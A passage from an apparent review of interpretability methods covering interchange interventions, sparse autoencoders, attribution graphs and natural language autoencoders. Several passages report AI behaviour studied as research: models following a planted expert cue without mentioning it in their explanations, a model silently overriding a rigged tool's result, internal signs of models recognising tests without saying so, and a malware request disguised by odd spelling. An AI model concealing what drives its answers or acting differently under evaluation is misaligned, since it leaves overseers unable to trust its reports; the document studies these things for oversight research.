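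Sutter and colleagues tested this on the equality task from the previous section, (w = x) = (y = z). For algorithms that compare the objects, interchange intervention accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in all three layers with flexible non-linear maps, so where the comparison appeared to happen depended on the type of map. The most flexible map achieved over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks.

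They also tested language models from the Pythia family on the task in which "Mary" is the correct name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. A non-linear map nevertheless matched the algorithm almost perfectly to models of every size, even before training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem extends in practice to untrained models that the theorem does not cover.

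A trained map can still fail. In the equality task, every type of map stayed near 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, since the network still seemed to encode the object. In the name task, a map trained on some names failed when tested on different ones. A lookup table would fail the same way, so testing on new names can expose a map that has only memorized its training data.

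Linear maps are a reasonable restriction if the network stores the relevant information linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map fit almost perfectly throughout. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify the linear assumption formally, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network on its task. Researchers should therefore report scores for several types of map, in addition to testing on new inputs and untrained networks.

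### A patch through an unused pathway

A linear map can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give an example with three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The network returns its input, x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second neuron can affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

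Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons. The activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied the third neuron from the source. The difference in the first neuron has activated the second neuron, which contributes nothing to the output in an ordinary run.

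Makelov and colleagues argue that patching a direction in a language model's MLP layer can easily work through a pathway the model does not normally use. In GPT-2 small, a matrix turns an MLP layer's 3,072 internal activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers. Any direction in the layer is the sum of a part that the matrix ignores and a part that affects its output. If patching along the second part alone has much less effect than patching along the whole direction, the original patch may depend on an unused pathway.

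They tested this on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that represented which name came first, once inside the MLP of layer 8 and once in the layer's complete activation. In the original runs, the correct name's logit was higher than the other's by about 3.5 on average, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction of the lead | Answers changed |
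|---|---|---|
| All internal activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of this direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the complete activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing everything inside the MLP slightly increased the lead, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of the lead. Most of this effect depended on the part of the direction that the matrix ignores, although patching that part alone did nothing. The direction in the complete activation did not have this problem, as the corresponding part of it still reduced the lead by 127.5%.

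Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in tests of factual recall. They also showed that patching along such a direction is approximately equivalent to making a simple edit to the layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers could change a model's answer about a fact by editing layers that did not seem to store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They calculate that even the third neuron in the small network, which clearly carries the input, fails the test, because patching only the part of its direction that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5.

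This result depends on a scaling mistake. Wu and colleagues use the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), but a patch along a direction requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 · 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third neuron passes the test. The misleading direction also passes. This network has only one output, so the relevant part of every direction that affects it lies along the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions here, although it can be informative in GPT-2, where the matrix has 768 outputs.

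Wu and colleagues have better arguments about the experiments. Intervening on the MLP changed 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find the information there, since the model solves the task in over 90% of cases. They also point out that lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts its lead by about half without affecting behavior. Makelov and colleagues defend measuring the lead because several components may each contribute part of an answer. Both groups agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached about 70% accuracy with the complete activation and 4% with the MLP.

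The factual recall experiment also has a weakness, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and only had to reproduce the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many facts and testing on others.

They add that the network's geometry allows more than one valid description. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network, where rotating the coordinates can make the misleading direction the one that carries the input, but argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix activations from different components. For explaining a prediction, the claim drawn from the patch matters more than whether the effect is called an "illusion". The patch inside the MLP shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that it produced the original answer. The −8% result for the whole MLP is evidence that it did not.

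### Deciding in advance what would refute a claim

In 2026, researchers proposed ways to prevent these mistakes by making claims more precise. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the quantity they want to measure, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. In the backup example, "A₁ was necessary" is ambiguous because the effect of removing A₁ is 0 if the backup may respond and −1 if it may not.

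An intervention also has to change only what the claim is about, but changing one internal feature can alter the effects of others with similar directions. To reduce this interference, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used a penalty to make a sparse autoencoder's features closer to perpendicular, inserted the autoencoder into the language model Gemma 2 2B, and trained the model further around it. When they swapped the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a math problem, the model wrote about Aquaman and still gave the correct answer, 624. The penalty made interventions more isolated without reducing accuracy on math problems, but the results apply to the retrained model, not the original.

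Eftekharizadeh (2026) adds in *What Would Falsify It?* that researchers should decide before the final test which result would refute their claim. He studied whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they later explain it. Multiple-choice questions began with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Three of the four models in the study mentioned the cue in at most 1.8% of their explanations. This does not show whether the computation behind the explanations used the cue, since it might have done so without the explanations mentioning it.

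For each common type of evidence, Eftekharizadeh specifies a control that preserves as much as possible except the identity of the cue:

| Apparent evidence | Alternative explanation | Finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Similar components of equal general importance account for as much |
| Activations from the answering run change the explanation run | Any foreign activation would do so | Activations from a run with another cue have the same effect |
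| A direction predicts the cue, and changing it affects the output | The direction affects the output for another reason | A direction fitted to shuffled cue labels has the same effect |

In his strongest result, a learned direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and had a larger effect than a random direction with matched geometry. But in the last control, a direction trained the same way on shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The remaining difference did not meet the criterion he had set in advance, although the comparison with random directions alone would have supported the claim.

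None of the three methods passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts. The experiment also changed both the cue's identity and whether the cue agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the evidence does not establish that the models use the cue, but not that they ignore it, because another internal pathway might carry it. This caution is justified because redundancy can hide a cause.

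The same approach works for a single prompt. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher might claim that the layer 5 activation for "Tower" carries the information that the city is Paris. The researcher measures the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" and allows only swaps with activations from prompts about other landmarks. If the claim is correct, swapping in an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum should reduce the lead, while one from a prompt about the Louvre should largely preserve it. If both reduce it equally, the swap may be disrupting the recall of any landmark, and the researcher has no evidence that the activation carries the city.

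## Explanations learned without labels or hypotheses

Every test in the previous section requires someone to first propose a hypothesis, such as that an activation carries the name of a city. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint review by five research groups, argue that the mechanisms inside language models are often too surprising to guess in advance. They recommend using unsupervised methods to generate hypotheses and targeted experiments to test them.

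Sparse autoencoders describe an activation as a list of features, where a feature is a direction in the activations rather than an input variable. Attribution graphs connect these features into a diagram of how one prompt led to one output. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences. All three learn by reproducing numbers the network has already computed.

### Sparse autoencoders

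A layer of a language model may compute a few thousand numbers for each token, but the model seems to represent many more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores them as overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in many of them. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe, a sparse autoencoder tries to separate these directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations aᵢ, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions dᵢ:

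a = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = c + Σ aᵢdᵢ.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

over activations from a large collection of text. The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction, the sum penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every aᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ.

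This objective doesn't refer to the network's output. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and many activations are close to (3, 3). The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 3) from 3 units each of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a penalty of 6λ, or from 4.24 units of the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 4.24λ, so training favors the diagonal. But the network's next layer may depend only on the first number. Setting the diagonal feature to zero then changes the output, so the feature looks like a cause, even though the second number, half of what the feature describes, has no effect.

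To explain one prediction, a researcher runs the model on the prompt, encodes the activation at some token and lists the active features. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", the list might include features named "Paris" and "famous buildings". As with any decodable property, these features are only known to be associated with the prediction until someone intervenes on them.

### How features get their names

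Training doesn't name the features it produces, so a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active, writes a label for what they have in common, and scores the label by how well it predicts the feature's activation on other text. OpenAI researchers automated this procedure for the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, and others later applied it to sparse autoencoders. Šekrst and Geld point out, as the OpenAI researchers had acknowledged, that the score cannot show whether a label describes what the feature does or something correlated with it.

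*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a mistake with features from a related method. One feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Based on examples of text, the researchers had labelled it "the sum ends in 5". Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one fits 37 + 58. The researchers could correct the label because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can run an equally complete test for a feature labelled "harmful request".

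Features can also be narrower than the concept a person has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as their number grew. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, so that the general feature represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". If a prompt mentions New York and the general feature is inactive, that doesn't mean the network ignored the fact that New York is a city.

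### Different features from the same network

Training a second autoencoder on the same activations can produce a different list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them between runs. Penalizing the sum of activations gave more stable results than the popular alternative of keeping a fixed number of the most active features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

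In reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular spellings.

The unstable features still reflected real structure, though. Suppose that some activations vary in every direction within a plane. One autoencoder may cover the plane with three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can rebuild every point, but they have no features in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in a synthetic model, where different runs recovered the same subspace but not the same features within it. Only the subspace is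 identifiable in the sense used earlier, so for a single prediction it is safer to report the effect of changing the whole subspace than to credit one of its features.

Heap and colleagues (2025) found that naming and reconstruction scores can be similar for trained language models and for models with random weights. A likely reason is that even a random network computes different activations for different words, so a feature can respond reliably to "Tuesday" although the network has learned nothing about days. A good naming score therefore shows that the name fits the feature's activations, but not that the network uses the feature for anything. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites this finding and responds by testing names through interventions, using features from attribution graphs.

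### How attribution graphs work

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, but not how one feature leads to another. An attribution graph adds these connections. It usually relies on transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP from its input instead of rebuilding an activation from itself. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues has features that each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its training minimizes

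Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ),

where y_ℓ is the output of the MLP in layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ is its reconstruction, dᵢ contains all the directions that feature i writes, and c is a constant. This objective rewards features that reproduce what each MLP computes, but they may do so by a different route.

A replacement model substitutes transcoder features for all of the original model's MLPs. The largest one built for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% figure leaves out the easiest cases.

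A model that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with three changes:

- Each layer and token gets a constant error term that supplies whatever the features miss.
- Attention heads keep their attention patterns from the original run. These are the weights with which they copy information from earlier tokens.
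- The steps that rescale activations keep their scale factors from the original run.

The local model gives exactly the original output on this prompt because its error terms absorb every discrepancy. The match would hold however bad the features were, so it isn't evidence that they are right.

Once these quantities are fixed, the direct connections between features are linear. If a source feature s has the activation a_s and its connection to a target feature t has the weight w, the edge between them is

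A(s → t) = a_s · w.

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, which the activation function turns into its activation. In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature promoting "Austin" receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "Texas" feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a "capital" feature, 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 from a "Dallas" feature and 0.4 from error terms. Its total input is 2.4. Without the direct contribution of "Texas", it would be 0.9.

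In the local model, this drop of 1.5 is an exact individual effect. It carries over to the original model only if removing "Texas" leaves the attention patterns, scale factors and error terms unchanged. A better reconstruction score doesn't test these assumptions. The features and their names come from unsupervised learning, but the claim that one feature promotes another depends on the assumptions too.

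Graphs for short prompts can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" gets 1.5/3 = 50% of the influence on the "Austin" feature, "capital" 27%, "Dallas" 10% and the error terms 13%. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

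B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes. Because influence is measured without signs, a feature that promotes the answer along one path and suppresses it equally along another can rank highly even though removing it would change nothing.

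People then group similar features by hand. Birardi and Paulo report that a published human analysis placed 21 features into five groups for the Dallas question in the open model Gemma 2 2B. Only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer flowed through these groups. A diagram of Dallas leading to Texas and then to Austin may therefore be correct and still leave out most of the computation.

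### Checking a graph in the original model

Researchers test a graph by changing features in the original model. For the Dallas question, Anthropic researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and inserted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept this as good evidence because the effect appeared in the original model's output, although the features came from a substitute model.

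Some successful tests are uninformative. Ameisen and colleagues usually kept attention patterns fixed during these experiments too, which they acknowledge makes confirmation of direct edges "nearly forced". If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will lower B almost by construction, so the real test is whether C also falls. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Such a test can show that a feature pushes the output in the predicted direction, but it exaggerates how much the answer depended on that feature.

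The size of the effects is harder to predict than their direction. In 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature and compared the change in later features with the influence shown in the graph, which gave a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local model and the original model and compared the effects on later activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over further layers, so short paths in a graph deserve more trust than long ones.

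An addition problem shows both the value and the limits of the graphs. For 36 + 59, the graph contained one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

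*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested a prediction that depends on a word the model has not yet written. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continued with "an", and the graph traced this to features for "accountant". In such prompts, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where a model had failed. Boosting random features did not help. Holding the other features fixed made the effects much weaker, so the planned word must have influenced the article partly through intermediate features. Testing an indirect path in this way is more convincing than testing a direct edge.

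To test the names of features, Birardi and Paulo first compared each feature's activations on several related prompts. Judging from the Dallas prompt alone, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is", but on the other prompts it was active on various words just before "capital", so they named it "Say (capital)". They then suppressed the features named for one case, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin, and amplified those named for another. A swap succeeded if the model gave the other case's answer. As a control, they used the same number of features from the same layers, chosen at random from outside the named groups.

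| Question | Successful swaps with named features | With random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

They did not freeze attention, so the setup did not force these results. They searched for the best combination of features and the best strength for each pair, but they also ran a search for the random sets. The experiment shows that the names carry causal information, which a naming score alone cannot establish. It is weaker evidence about how the model reaches the answer, because the named groups include features for the answer itself, and amplifying "Sacramento" may be enough to make the model write it.

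Graphs can also identify useful targets that a list of active features would miss. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built graphs for image generators in *DifFRACT*. They changed equal numbers of features to stop a model from giving an object its usual color. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the color feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. The search was exploratory. They inspected about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, and kept a graph if it suggested something they could test.

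### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention sometimes removes the step that needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is a sum of products of features at the two tokens, so the researchers could list the feature pairs that contributed most. The heads that copied "Sally" responded to a feature meaning "name of an aunt or uncle". When the researchers removed this feature from the attention calculation of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names of aunts.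 Freezing the other heads' attention patterns more than halved the number of heads needed, probably because those heads otherwise compensated, as in the Hydra effect. The extension uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original activations.

By default, a graph also omits inactive features, even though an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress a "can't answer" feature. If they do this by mistake for an unknown person, the model can give a false answer. In a separate example, someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on those words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's refusal back to the prompt.

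The review by Lindsey and colleagues adds that transcoders can break up geometric structure. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas the graphs show lookup tables for pairs of digits. The review calls a graph an "execution trace" because it shows how the model computed 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general. That is enough to explain one prediction, but only if the lookup tables correspond to steps the original network takes.

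### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that doesn't require anyone to name features or read graphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to explain. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Both train to minimize

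E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

The method still uses some outside guidance. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and first trained both copies on its summaries. A penalty also kept the verbalizer close to this style. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

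In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The generated texts suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph provided causal evidence for this hypothesis, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool had returned anything.

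### What reconstruction rewards

A text can receive a high reward without explaining anything. For example, if every activation had a catalog number and the reconstructor knew the catalog, the text "item 4,217" would produce a perfect reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does.

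Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that the reward can even miss correct information. If activations and reconstructions have length 1, the lowest possible average loss for a text z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all activations that would lead to this text. Suppose an activation points east, west, north or south with equal probability. The text "east or north" rules out two directions. The average of the remaining ones has length 0.71, so the loss is 0.59. The text "east or west" also rules out two, but the remaining ones cancel out, so the loss is 2, the same as with no text at all. Yet the next layer of the network might depend on exactly this distinction.

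Lek and colleagues propose a reconstructor that also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the text to remove the noise. "East or west" is now useful because it excludes directions that the noisy copy does not rule out. In three models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the increase in unsupported claims.

A reward for reconstruction also barely penalizes false details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect reconstruction is 1, the original texts scored 0.84, but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the claims. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the information. The score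 survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to come from the general topic.

In small artificial tasks with known answers, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs, meaning that the reconstruction depended on false wording. This dependence mostly disappeared with an independently trained reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own models, where translating the texts into French or shuffling their paragraphs hardly affected reconstruction. This makes a hidden code unlikely in those models, but the texts can still be wrong in their details.

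### Informative texts with false claims

After the initial training on summaries, the reconstructions of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. That share later rose to between 60% and 80%. The texts also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

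A reader with the original prompt could probably have answered these questions too. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) therefore looked for information that a model does not report when asked. Qwen3-8B had to determine a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when given generated descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. This means the activations contained information that the model had not reported, but it does not show that the information influenced the model's other answers.

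The same texts contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

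Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They measured how often a judge who saw only the generated text could classify the original passage or pick its true continuation from ten options. They also measured how many claims in the generated text were not supported by the passage.

| Model explained | Classification correct | Continuation correct | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
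|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

These rates may overstate how often the texts misdescribe the activations, because a statement can be correct about the activations without being supported by the passage. For example, the activations may encode a plan to write "rabbit" before the word appears. But many of the errors are clear, such as an invented name for a person the passage names.

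When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for the Claude models. Both results may be right, since the studies used different models and judges, but neither suggests that better reconstruction will make the texts more truthful.

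Rewarding accuracy directly does help. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded claims the passage supported and penalized false ones, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they applied this reward throughout training, the texts became vague. The reward also cannot check claims about what the model being explained intends or believes, because the passage doesn't contain the answer.

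Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied one such belief, the suspicion that a prompt is a test. They took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the verbalizer's text for any of them mentioned an evaluation. They counted 4% of conversations from Anthropic's internal use of a coding tool, and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its answers. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the activations toward awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial prompts or of benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The experiments show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but the description of that state as a belief comes from the verbalizer.

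### Turning edited texts back into activations

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and test the effect. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The text generated at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every reference to the rabbit, its habit and its carrots into a mouse, its house and its cheese. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added a multiple of the difference to the original activation:

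h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, with Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text).

With a large enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The researchers report that the intervention worked about half the time, and some completions were incoherent. A stricter test, which replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same test consistently produced "mouse" at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

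Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the difference might have just made that word more likely. In another experiment, the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting difference made odd answers much more common, while adding a random direction had less effect. The edit did not name any number. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

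Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captures a belief that influenced the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the added difference may instead act like a new sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. This more cautious interpretation fits the evidence better, because the experiment shows that the model responds to the content of the edit, not that the unedited text correctly described why it had chosen an even number. Similarly, one explanation of the couplet mentioned a nonexistent heading, "Foolish poetry!". Changing the heading to "Serious poetry!" in the explanation might also affect the next line, but the original claim would still be false.

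Bazzani and Mossing tested more directly whether the texts identify a cause. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and ran the question again to see whether the answer changed. A language model then judged, from the generated text alone, whether the square had influenced the answer. Its accuracy improved during the first 100 training steps but not afterward, though reconstruction kept improving, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised it much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

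## Causal and unsupervised methods compared on the same tests

A natural language autoencoder can describe almost any activation, but its descriptions may not identify what caused an answer. Comparing such methods with causal ones requires two standards, flexibility and reliability. Flexibility is the range of questions a method can address without new labels, hypotheses or training. Reliability is whether its claims predict the effects of interventions, repeat across runs and hold on new inputs.

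Once trained, a sparse autoencoder can list features for any prompt, including ones nobody anticipated. Distributed alignment search learns the subspace that carries one chosen variable, so it has to be trained again for each new variable. The autoencoder is more flexible but not necessarily reliable, since a second one trained on the same activations may list different features.

Most direct comparisons measure only part of reliability. They also start from a variable or concept that a person has already named, so they do not measure a method's ability to find one that nobody had thought of.

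### An answer key for one task

Sparse autoencoders are hard to evaluate because nobody knows a language model's true features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a reference to compare them against, for the task in which GPT-2 small has to write "Mary" rather than "John". They described each prompt by three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. They used labels for these attributes to compute a supervised dictionary, a set of directions that represent the attributes' values. They then ran the same three tests on this dictionary and several autoencoders.

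One test checks whether the features capture what the task needs. Let a be an activation and â its reconstruction from the features. Replacing a with â should preserve the lead of "Mary" over "John". Replacing a with E[â] + (a − â), which keeps the reconstruction error but replaces the reconstruction with its average, should eliminate that lead.

Another test edits the activation. Suppose we want the model to act as if the prompt had named Anna instead of Mary. We subtract some of the active features and add some from a prompt that differs only in this name. The output should then match the one we get from swapping in that prompt's whole activation. Makelov and colleagues also counted the changed features and measured the size of the edit, because replacing everything would always work. They chose the features separately for each prompt and ignored what the features seemed to mean, so an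 autoencoder could succeed even if its features didn't match the attributes a person would choose. The last test takes meaning into account by comparing the prompts on which a feature is active with the prompts that have a given attribute.

The autoencoders learned interpretable features but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. Autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer changes per edit than those trained on general web text. Makelov and colleagues also found that when one attribute had a slightly larger magnitude in the activations than another, the autoencoder tended to learn only the larger one, even if the smaller one affected the output. This is predictable when training for reconstruction, since leaving out a weak signal adds little to the error. The autoencoders also tended to split binary attributes into many features without a clear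 meaning.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key consists of attributes a person would pick, so scoring against it may underrate a dictionary that divides the task differently. This problem matters less for the editing test, which doesn't depend on what the features mean, and the autoencoders fell short there too.

### Locating a known variable

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended such comparisons to more tasks and larger models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Arora and colleagues later tested Matryoshka attribution on this benchmark. Part of it tests how well methods find where a network stores a particular variable.

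In two-digit addition, for example, the variable might be the carried digit. In 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so we carry a 1 and get 42. In 30 + 47, the carried digit is 0. If we copy only the carried digit from the second sum into the first, the answer should become 32. A method has to find a part of the activations that has this effect when swapped, and it is scored by interchange intervention accuracy.

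For multiple-choice questions, the proposed variable is the position of the right answer. The researchers change both the order of the options and the letters that label them. If the right answer is fourth in the source prompt, swapping the position variable should make the model give the letter of the fourth option in the base prompt.

The benchmark also includes RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024), which tests whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing the others. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the source prompt is about Tokyo. Swapping in Tokyo's continent should change the answer to "Asia", but swapping in its country or language should leave the answer as "Europe". Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so a method that changes every attribute at once should get only about half right.

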